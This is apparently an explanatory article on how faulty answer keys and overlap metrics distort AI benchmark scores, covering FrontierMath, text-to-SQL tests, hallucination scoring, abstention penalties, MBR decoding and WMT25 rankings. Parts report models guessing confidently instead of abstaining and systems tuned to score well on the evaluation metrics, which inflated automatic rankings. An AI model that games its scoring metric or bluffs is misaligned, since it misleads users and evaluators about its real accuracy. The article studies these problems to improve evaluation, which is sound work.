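Even tests that specialists write and vet carefully can have many faults. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly private mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June, after human review, the figure had risen to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338.

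If a model had solved every problem correctly but lost a mark for each of those faults, it would have scored about 58% on the old version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set of the new version and 88% on its hardest tier, so the old answer keys could have hidden much of that ability.

### Why some corrections change the ranking

After FrontierMath's correction, every score rose, but Epoch AI found that the ranking stayed similar. The order of models on Humanity's Last Exam also stayed the same overall, although GPT-5.2 went from third to first on the repaired questions. These results support the argument that imperfect references are good enough for comparing systems.

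Correcting faulty test items can change how systems rank. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two tests in which systems turn questions into database queries. Counting ambiguous questions as faulty, they found faults in 52.8% of the items in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of the items they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 systems. Some systems moved by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

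A score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so chance accounts for some of this movement. But the systems' ranking on these questions had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full test when the old keys were used, and 0.32 when the corrected keys were used. The corrections must therefore explain a good part of the change.

The difference between the tests probably comes from how easily a system can repeat a wrong key. A wrong key in FrontierMath may be a long number that no other line of reasoning would produce. In BIRD, one question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its key uses a column for "K-12", which includes kindergarten. The background note supplied with the question also equates the two, so a system gets the mark by following the note and may lose it by noticing the mistake.

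Suppose 10% of a test's keys are wrong. System X is right on 95% of the sound items and never repeats a wrong key. System Y is right on only 88% of the sound items but repeats 70% of the wrong keys. Their scores are

X = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855

Y = 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.862

Y wins by 0.7 points. If somebody corrected the keys, X would regain the marks it lost for correct answers and would score 95%, assuming it did as well on those items as on the others. Y would score at most 82.2%, since it is wrong on at least 70% of the items with faulty keys.

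In general, if a share e of the keys is wrong, a system that is right on a share a of the sound items and repeats a share m of the wrong keys scores

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

When no system repeats any wrong keys, m is zero for all of them, so the faults reduce every score by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. X would still lead Y, by 85.5% to 79.2%, but the gap would be narrower and an evaluator would need more questions to be sure that X is better.

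To overtake X, Y has to repeat enough wrong keys to make up for its lower accuracy. With 10% of the keys wrong, it needs to repeat just over 63% of them. With 42% wrong, just under 10% is enough. With 1% wrong, Y can't catch up even if it repeats them all. A small number of wrong keys can therefore change the order of two systems only when they are close in ability.

A system may repeat a wrong answer in the key because it shares the annotator's misconception, or because it has seen the key. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which deals with choosing the meaning of a word in context, suggests detecting systems that have memorised a public key by correcting the key and measuring accuracy on the changed items. A system that memorised the old answers will keep giving them, so its accuracy on those items should fall.

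The choice of which reference answers to check can also distort a ranking. For *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test on long documents, reviewers checked questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. This finds wrong reference answers efficiently, but it misses any that the system's answers matched. The corrections are also likely to favour that system over its rivals. The paper acknowledges that the error rate for the whole test remains unknown.

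### The ceiling set by the reference

A system that never repeats a wrong key can't score more than 1 − e. In the example, X can gain at most 4.5 points by correctly answering every item that has a correct key, but it could gain up to 10 points by learning to repeat the wrong keys.

The closer a system gets to this ceiling, the less we can learn about it from the points it loses. X loses 14.5 points, 10 of them because of wrong keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports something similar for image recognition, after correcting the labels in a test made up of images that earlier models had failed on. The best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, and about half of its original errors had been on images for which the key had no correct answer.

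Those figures come from lenient scoring, which still accepts the wrong original labels. Fully correcting the answer key also removes marks. For the best model, 26% of the answers first marked wrong were re-marked as right, but 13% of those first marked right were re-marked as wrong because they named things that weren't in the picture. A net rise in accuracy can therefore hide many changes in both directions.

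Graded metrics such as BLEU and chrF give the highest possible score to a copy of the reference, so a better translation must score lower because it differs from the reference. If the reference is perfect except for one mistranslated word, a system that corrects the word scores below one that copies the mistake. In the 2024 WMT evaluations, annotators found that the best systems had done better than the reference, which a metric that only measured similarity to that reference could not have shown.

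## How confidently wrong answers earn high scores

The drug sentence without its "not" scored well against a correct reference. The same can happen whenever an output's meaning depends on one word, such as a date, a name or a dose.

Suppose someone asks when a battle took place, and the reference answer, "The battle took place in 1645", is correct. The table gives the token F1 of four possible outputs.

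| Output | Status | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The battle took place in 1643 | wrong | 0.83 |
| It happened in 1645 | right | 0.40 |
| 1645 | right | 0.29 |
| I do not know | no answer | 0 |

The wrong sentence shares five of its six words with the reference. Each word counts for a sixth of the score, although only the year answers the question. BLEU is hardly stricter. Its four precisions are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which gives a score of 0.76. A wrong word lowers the score less when the reference is longer. One wrong word in twenty leaves an F1 of 0.95. "I do not know" gets the lowest score of the four answers, although it misleads nobody.

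Overlap metrics score a wrong dose the same way as a wrong date, although a wrong dose can be more dangerous. If the reference is "Take 5 mg twice a day with food", the output "Take 50 mg twice a day with food" has a token F1 of 0.88, while the correct instruction "Take 5 mg two times daily with food" gets 0.63. chrF compares characters, and the tenfold overdose differs from the reference by only one added zero.

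Language models are prone to this kind of mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses models that have only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that such a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Errors in grammar and spelling are rare because their patterns recur constantly. A model can therefore learn how sentences about battles usually go without learning the year of a particular battle, and its answer may match the reference in everything but the year.

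### Statements that score higher than questions

Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, tested how metrics rate an invalid output that uses the right words. In question generation, a system gets a passage and an answer, and has to write a question that leads to that answer. They took 96 items from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two passages, and scored four kinds of candidate against the original question. The average ROUGE-L scores were:

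- 0.34 for new questions, written by people who followed the original instructions
- 0.26 for questions that require only one of the passages
- 0.40 for statements that reuse words from the original question but ask nothing
- 0.10 for random questions from the training set

All five reference-based metrics in the test, including BERTScore and the learned metric BLEURT, gave the statements the highest average score. GPT-3.5 had written the statements specifically to reuse those words, so the result shows that the metrics are easy to fool but provides little evidence of how often ordinary systems fool them.

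In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, closer to normal use, people wrote questions for 748 SQuAD items, then wrote a second question for each after seeing which words from the passage the reference had used. Their average ROUGE-L rose from 37.8 to 53.6 (out of 100), and BLEU more than doubled. But the questions hardly improved on the researchers' own metric, in which a language model checks whether a question is natural, answerable and suitably complex. The first set scored 74.0 and the second 74.2. Before the hint, people had scored lower on ROUGE-L than BART, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, which got 44.8, so an evaluator who relied on ROUGE-L would have concluded that BART wrote better questions.

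Scoring without a reference doesn't automatically help. The RQUGE metric scores a question by how well a question-answering model can answer it. It gave the one-passage questions a higher score (0.84) than the valid new ones (0.77), probably because the one-passage questions were easier.

### ROUGE as a label for right and wrong

Researchers also use overlap to decide which answers count as false when they test hallucination detectors, which estimate whether a model's answer is wrong. A common rule treats an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score reaches 0.3. In the battle example, the wrong answer, a sentence with "1643", passes easily, while the correct answer, "1645" on its own, just fails. A detector that flagged only the wrong answer would therefore be marked as mistaken on both.

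Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested six detectors on answers by a Llama and a Mistral model to questions from three datasets. They labelled the answers right or wrong, first with ROUGE-L and then with a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The table gives four detectors' AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of an answer were by the model's own estimate, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Eigenscore and eRank measure patterns in the model's internal activity.

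| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Semantic entropy was the best detector for both models with the judge's labels, but for neither with ROUGE's. The largest drop when switching from ROUGE's labels to the judge's was for perplexity on one dataset with Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a fall of 45.9%, but they divide by the lower figure, and measured from the starting point it is 31%. Two of the Llama results in the table rose slightly, so using ROUGE's labels doesn't inflate every detector's score.

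People also marked 200 answers. The judge's agreement with people was 0.723, and ROUGE's was 0.142. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller for typical answers.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why faulty labels can change the ranking of detectors. Labelling errors that are unrelated to a detector's scores pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically favouring any detector. But if the labels and the detector share a bias, the detector looks better or worse than it is.

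Length is one such bias. Suppose the reference is "1645", and one model answers "1645" while another answers "The battle took place in 1645". Both are right, but the longer answer has a ROUGE-L score of only 0.29 and is labelled wrong. If the detector uses the probability of the whole answer, and each word has a probability of 0.9, the short answer has a probability of 0.9 and the long one 0.53. The detector therefore rates the long answer as more doubtful and gets credit for detecting an error, even though the answer is correct.

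In their experiments, a "detector" that only measured answer length did fairly well with labels from overlap or embedding metrics but came last with labels from judge models.

Santilli and colleagues also compared the labels with those four people gave to 450 answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. ROUGE-L's kappa was about 0.2 with a threshold of 0.3 and about 0 with a threshold of 0.5. The judge model's kappa was between 0.80 and 0.85, almost as high as the agreement between the people (0.83 to 0.86). For short factual questions with a sound reference, then, a good judge model can label answers as right or wrong nearly as reliably as a person.

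A simpler rule, which accepts any answer containing all the reference's words in order, scored between 0.71 and 0.75. But a model could exploit that rule by listing several guesses, such as "1643, 1644 or 1645".

### When the reference is shorter than the answer

Overlap scoring can also reject nearly every answer, right or wrong. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) collected 3,000 answers to questions from five datasets, including one of medical exam questions, and had people mark whether each answer matched the reference. ROUGE-L agreed with their judgements only 28.6% of the time. Its other reported scores imply that it accepted about 50 of the roughly 2,200 right answers and hardly any of the wrong ones.

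The references in these datasets are often a word or a phrase, while chatbots answer in sentences. One question asks whether two film directors had the same nationality, and the reference is "yes". A Mistral model replied that both were American and had the same nationality, which is correct but doesn't contain "yes". With a one-word reference, no answer longer than five words can reach a ROUGE-L score of 0.3.

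Shortening the battle reference to "1645" would remove the near-copy problem, because the sentence with "1643" would score 0. But the same sentence with the right year would score only 0.29. The risk of rewarding near-copies is greatest where references and outputs are both full sentences, as in translation and summarisation.

Judge models also varied widely in how often they agreed with people on these 3,000 answers. GPT-4o agreed 83.6% of the time. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed 56.2% of the time, and its verdicts had almost no correlation with people's. A specialised model that estimates whether one text implies another did as well as GPT-4o with a small fraction of the computation, and reached 84.5% when combined with a check for the reference's exact words.

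### Common answers and true answers

A false answer can also resemble what many people would say. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They pass through the digestive system, but a model trained on a lot of folklore might answer that they grow in your stomach. The largest models in the original tests were generally the least truthful, perhaps because they were better at imitating human text. Those models are now very old, and Kalai and colleagues point out that later stages of training reduce common misconceptions.

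TruthfulQA stores false reference answers as well as true ones. One of its automatic scores takes an output's highest similarity to a true reference and subtracts its highest similarity to a false one. Suppose the battle question had "The battle took place in 1643" as a false reference. With similarity measured by token F1, a model that gave this answer would score 0.83 − 1, or −0.17, and one that copied the true reference would score +0.17. The method works only for mistakes that somebody has anticipated. A model that answered "The battle took place in 1644" would be equally close to both references and score 0.

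The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, and separately measures whether a reply is informative. Most benchmarks score a refusal to answer the same as a wrong answer.

### Why guessing pays

This creates a problem that better comparison can't solve. Suppose a perfect judge gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

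p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

which is never below the 0 it gets for abstaining. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday should still name a date, because it has one chance in 365 of being right.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for answering "I don't know". They argue that developers choose models and training methods by these scores, and so favour models that guess when unsure. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

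*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

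An obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above 0 when p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the evaluator sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 version misprints the 3 as a 2, which would give a threshold of 67%.) Suppose a model is 60% sure that the battle took place in 1645. At the 50% threshold, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At the 75% threshold, the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

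Evaluators can write the same rule in other ways that reward the same choices. A right answer can earn 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0, so the expected score for answering is p − t.

Error penalties are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can abstain when a mistake would be serious and guess otherwise. They also want established benchmarks to do this, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every major leaderboard still rewards guessing.

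### Limits of the rule

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry does more harm than one about an acronym, and an evaluator seldom knows what the user will do with an answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the model is given it in advance. They accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. Under this rule, 1643 and 1066 are equally wrong as dates for the battle, and an answer like "in the 1640s, I think" does not fit neatly into any category.

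Stiff penalties also require very accurate marking. If the marking rejects a share f of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the chance of earning the point falls from p to p(1 − f), and answering pays only when

p(1 − f) > t

The matching rule that rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 would accept only 89.6% of answers even from a model that was rightly certain of every one. At the 90% threshold, such a model would score higher by never answering. Lenient marking rewards bluffing again. The judge model from the same comparison accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so at a stated threshold of 50%, answering would raise a model's expected score once its confidence exceeded about 33%.

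### Tests of stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tried their rule on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce false answers: a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the prompt didn't state a scoring rule, this method cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, it improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where the method chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

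All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, though not nearly enough. Without the double-answer method, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better by always abstaining.

Smaller models respond even less. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In some prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

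| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the extra line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, while the threshold made almost no difference. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less when mistakes were penalised more heavily. Some also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were carefully following the rule.

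One explanation is that the models had no usable estimate of their own confidence. To test this, Moon showed them an answer they had given earlier, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to submit it. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth submitting at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the choice was abstract, with no question attached. Two larger models reached 0.31 and 0.46 when shown their own answers, but the threshold still barely affected how often they abstained on real questions.

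Moon also reports mixed results from earlier work. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. *I-CALM* (2026) offered models 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with confidence p expects 2p − 1 points from answering, which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining when p is above 70%. According to Moon, the models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

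Developers can train models with such penalties or apply the threshold outside the model. Moon tried the second option, having the model answer every question and then asking it whether its answer was correct. A separate formula, fitted to questions with known answers, converted the reply into a probability, and the system submitted the answer only if that probability exceeded t. It submitted 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50% it clearly beat the prompt that offered "I abstain", but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of.

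The formula also has to suit the questions. Moon fitted it to TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, then applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. At the 75% threshold, the system submitted too many wrong answers and scored worse than if it had always abstained.

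## What happens when outputs are selected by their score

BLEU's errors on single sentences may cancel out over a test set, as Papineni and colleagues argued. But a system that generates many candidates and keeps only the highest-scoring one tends to keep candidates whose scores are too high. A metric can therefore be right on average over all the candidates and still overrate the selected ones.

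### How much of the gain is real

Let q be an output's quality and e the metric's error, each measured from its average, so that the score is s = q + e. If q and e are independent and normally distributed, the average quality of outputs with score s is

E[q | s] = s × var(q) / (var(q) + var(e))

Selection depends only on the scores, so the formula also applies to the selected output. If quality and error vary equally, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality, and the other half is error.

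For example, suppose both have a standard deviation of 2 points, which gives the score a standard deviation of 2.8. The highest of 128 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring output therefore scores about 7.3 points above average, but its quality is only 3.7 points above average.

The share of the gain that is real also depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. If a better translation system produces candidates whose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the metric's errors stay the same size, that share is only a fifth. A metric can therefore become a worse basis for selection just because translation has improved.

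With normal errors, selection still raises quality on average, and more candidates are always better. This changes if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Consider how much likelier an output that is 2 points better than average is to exceed a given score than an average output. With normal errors it is 17 times as likely to exceed 6 points, and 110 times as likely to exceed 10. If the chance of an error above t instead falls as 1/t³, the ratio is

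(t / (t − 2))³

which is about 2 at 10 points and 1.06 at 100. As t grows, the ratio approaches 1 for any fixed difference in quality, so a very high score no longer distinguishes good outputs from average ones. Since no translation can be better than perfect, the average quality of outputs scoring above t falls back to the average of all outputs.

Real scores usually have a maximum, but a rare flaw that earns a large bonus has a similar effect. Suppose 1% of the candidates in the first example have a flaw that adds 20 points to the score and doesn't affect quality. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 10%, and the winner's quality is on average 2.0 points above the mean. With 128 candidates, the chance rises to 72%, and the average gain in quality drops to 1.4 points. The larger number of candidates raises the winner's score but lowers its quality, without any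 training.

The same problem arises when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are right, and a comparison accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts nine of each, so half of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the comparison classified 90% of the candidates correctly. If a second comparison had the same error rates but its errors were independent of the first one's, 90% of the answers that passed both would be right, but if it made the same errors, half would still be wrong.

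### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation provides a good test of this, because developers often select translations with the same metrics that evaluators use. One way to select them is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which has four steps:

1. The system generates many different translations of the same text by sampling from its probabilities.
2. A reference-based metric scores each translation against every other one, as if the other were a reference.
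3. The software averages each translation's scores.
4. It keeps the translation with the highest average.

If the system's probabilities resemble a human translator's choices, a translation's average score estimates how well it would score against an unknown human reference. Comparing 128 samples with one another takes 16,256 metric calculations.

Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel has been sent, and the seller's reply means "not yet". A system produces three translations of the reply, and the table shows the token F1 of each.

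| Translation | Average F1 with the other two |
|---|---|
| It has not shipped yet | 0.47 |
| It is not in stock yet | 0.73 |
| It is not in stock | 0.65 |

Two of the three samples make the same mistake, so MBR decoding selects the second translation, which is wrong. The method filters out errors that occur in only one sample, but it favours errors that the system makes often. A metric that also compares the translation with the source text could in principle catch this error.

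### Higher scores without better translations

Earlier studies found that annotators preferred translations selected by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Developers commonly assumed that they could avoid bias by selecting translations with one metric and evaluating them with another. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested that assumption.

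They sampled 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of many metrics to select one. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which produces a single translation by always choosing the most probable next token. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs. MetricX estimates errors, so lower scores are better.

| Selected with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF | BLEU |
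|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

On every metric in the full comparison, the best score went to the translations selected with that metric. Selection with MetricX cut MetricX's own error estimate by 58%. It also improved XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-XXL scores, which an evaluator might take as independent confirmation. But the same translations scored slightly below greedy ones on COMET-22 and far below them on the overlap metrics.

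Annotators then used the MQM scheme to mark errors in the translations of 400 texts for each of six language pairs. The same person marked every version of a text, so a strict annotator affected all versions alike. Selection with a single metric didn't generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese to English, even though other learned metrics had rated those translations as significantly better.

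Selecting translations with learned metrics tended to improve fluency in translations into high-resource languages, but it reduced accuracy in most language pairs. For Chinese user reviews, selection with MetricX reduced the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

The seller's reply comes from this study. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. An annotator gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy, but MetricX scored it better than the correct greedy translation (0.26 against 0.66, where lower means fewer estimated errors). CometKiwi-XXL and COMET-22 both scored it worse than the greedy translation.

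Independent, normally distributed errors can't fully explain why quality failed to rise, because even with such errors, selection should help at least a little. One reason may be that greedy translations were already better than a typical sample, so selection had to make up that difference before it could improve on them. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains came mostly from fluency and style, and that modern language models already write fluently. When all the candidates are fluent, they differ less in quality, so the metric's errors matter more. Mistakes that recur across the samples add to the problem.

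The human scores are not perfectly reliable either. In the seller example, the annotator gave 5 penalty points to a translation that said the item "is not yet ready" and none to one that said it "was not ready yet". Only one annotator scored each translation, and all the translations came from one model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

### Why a second metric may not help

Learned metrics often make similar errors because they share training data or design. If two metrics' errors are correlated, translations selected with one will also get inflated scores from the other. Suppose both metrics have the same variances as in the first example and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Selecting translations with the first metric raises their score on that metric by 7.3 points, their score on the second by 5.5 and their quality by 3.7. An evaluator who relies on the second metric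 will overestimate the improvement in quality by about 50%.

The same reasoning explains why combining metrics can help. The average of k metrics has an error variance of

var(e) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. With four metrics and independent errors, the real share of the gain rises from 50% to 80%. With a correlation of 0.5 it rises to only 62%, and even an unlimited number of metrics can't raise it above 67%.

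Kovacs and colleagues combined metrics by ranking the 128 candidates with each metric and keeping the candidate with the best average rank. The most successful combination used all the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, from MetricX and COMET-22 to chrF and BLEU. Annotators rated its translations significantly better than greedy ones overall, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. Adding metrics that are weak on their own can evidently improve selection, probably because their errors differ.

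### WMT25's automatic and human rankings

The WMT25 translation contest shows how much such bias can distort a ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined five scores: two from judge models without references, two from the learned metrics MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL with references where available, and one from the reference-free metric CometKiwi. The organisers expected the combination to reduce bias, but warned that learned metrics agree closely with one another and that some developers had used the same kind of judge as a reward signal.

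The official ranking in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) came from annotators, who marked errors and, for most language pairs, scored each passage from 0 to 100. Automatic scoring had ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, first in 15 of the 16 language pairs. Among the machine systems that annotators scored, it came first in only one of those 15, English to Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and was in the leading group in 14 of the 16 pairs.

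The table shows some of the largest moves. It counts only the machine systems that annotators also scored, 18 in each of these language pairs.

| Language pair | System | Place by automatic score | Place by human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | 2 | 16 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 12 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 10 | 1 |
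| English to Japanese | In2x | 2 | 12 |
| English to Japanese | Mistral Medium | 10 | 3 |
| English to Chinese | Claude 4 | 12 | 3 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT fell because its developers had used a larger version of XCOMET and a judge model as rewards in training. Other systems fell similarly, and at least some of their developers had used metrics in training or to re-rank candidates. WMT25 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of selecting outputs during translation.

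Another cause of the Arabic results is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, which metrics that aren't given the target language are likely to miss. All three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first or joint first, but annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 judge, whose prompt named the target language, gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, Gemini 84.5 and GPT-4.1's own translations 84.1. Averaging the five scores hid the judge's disagreement with the learned metrics.

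English to Czech shows a smaller version of the same pattern. The learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Gemini, while both judge models put Gemini slightly ahead, as the annotators did. But the judges also put GPT-4.1 ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT, although the annotators gave GPT-4.1 80.8 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 87.1.

For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, because they didn't know whether the learned metrics worked for these languages. In Bhojpuri, chrF++ and the annotators chose the same top three machine systems, and both put Gemini first. This suggests that a simple metric can be useful when developers haven't tuned their systems to it. In Maasai, chrF++ put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and the annotators put it fifth, but no system scored even 10 out of 100, so the order means little.

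Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system. In 12 of the 15 language pairs where it had ranked first on automatic metrics, it came between second and fifth among the machine systems. It was also the best overall in the contest's category for open-weight models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Optimising for metrics may therefore have improved its translations, but by less than the scores suggested.

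The human ranking has its own errors. Agreement between annotators on the same texts ranged from a correlation of 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, the language pair with the largest falls. Agreement was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, so the exact places there are less certain.

Some annotators marked every word of a Serbian translation as an error because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. A researcher then rescored nine of the translations on 40 documents. Claude 4 and another system seemed to have received too much credit and human translation too little, but Gemini still came first.

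### Human evaluation of every system

The automatic scores at WMT25 also decided which systems people would evaluate. The organisers chose the eight highest-scoring systems in the smaller open category, then added the highest-scoring of the rest, usually up to a total of 18. The others kept their automatic rank as their official result. Selecting by score can exclude a good system that scores badly. In Egyptian Arabic, IRB-MT ranked 17th of the 18 by automatic score but sixth with annotators, so a system just below the cut might also have done well.

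In March 2026, Kocmi announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system at the next contest, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". WMT (2026) allows exceptions for obviously broken systems and, if there are far too many entries, for the weakest systems outside the open category. The organisers also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

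WMT says that annotators will score weaker systems less and less often as results come in, to limit the cost. A system that gets unusually low scores early could then have fewer chances to recover, so random error can still affect selection. But developers can't consult the annotators thousands of times while building a system, so the annotators' errors are much harder to exploit than a metric's.

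The evaluation will also be contrastive, meaning that an annotator judges several translations of the same text at once. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) examines this approach. It should make comparisons fairer, because a strict or lenient annotator affects all the translations alike. The organisers are due to present the results at a conference in Budapest, which WMT lists for 28 and 29 October 2026.

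## What happens when a model is trained to match references

Training changes what a model writes, whereas selecting outputs by score can only choose among those it already produces. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both raise similarity without raising correctness, but in different ways.

### Learning the form of an answer without the facts

In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's replies, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users had shared online.

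The imitation model looked excellent at first. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of its replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. It also matched ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself 83% on a second try. Word overlap with ChatGPT's reply was 19.5 for LLaMA, 42.5 for the imitation model and 49.2 for ChatGPT's second try.

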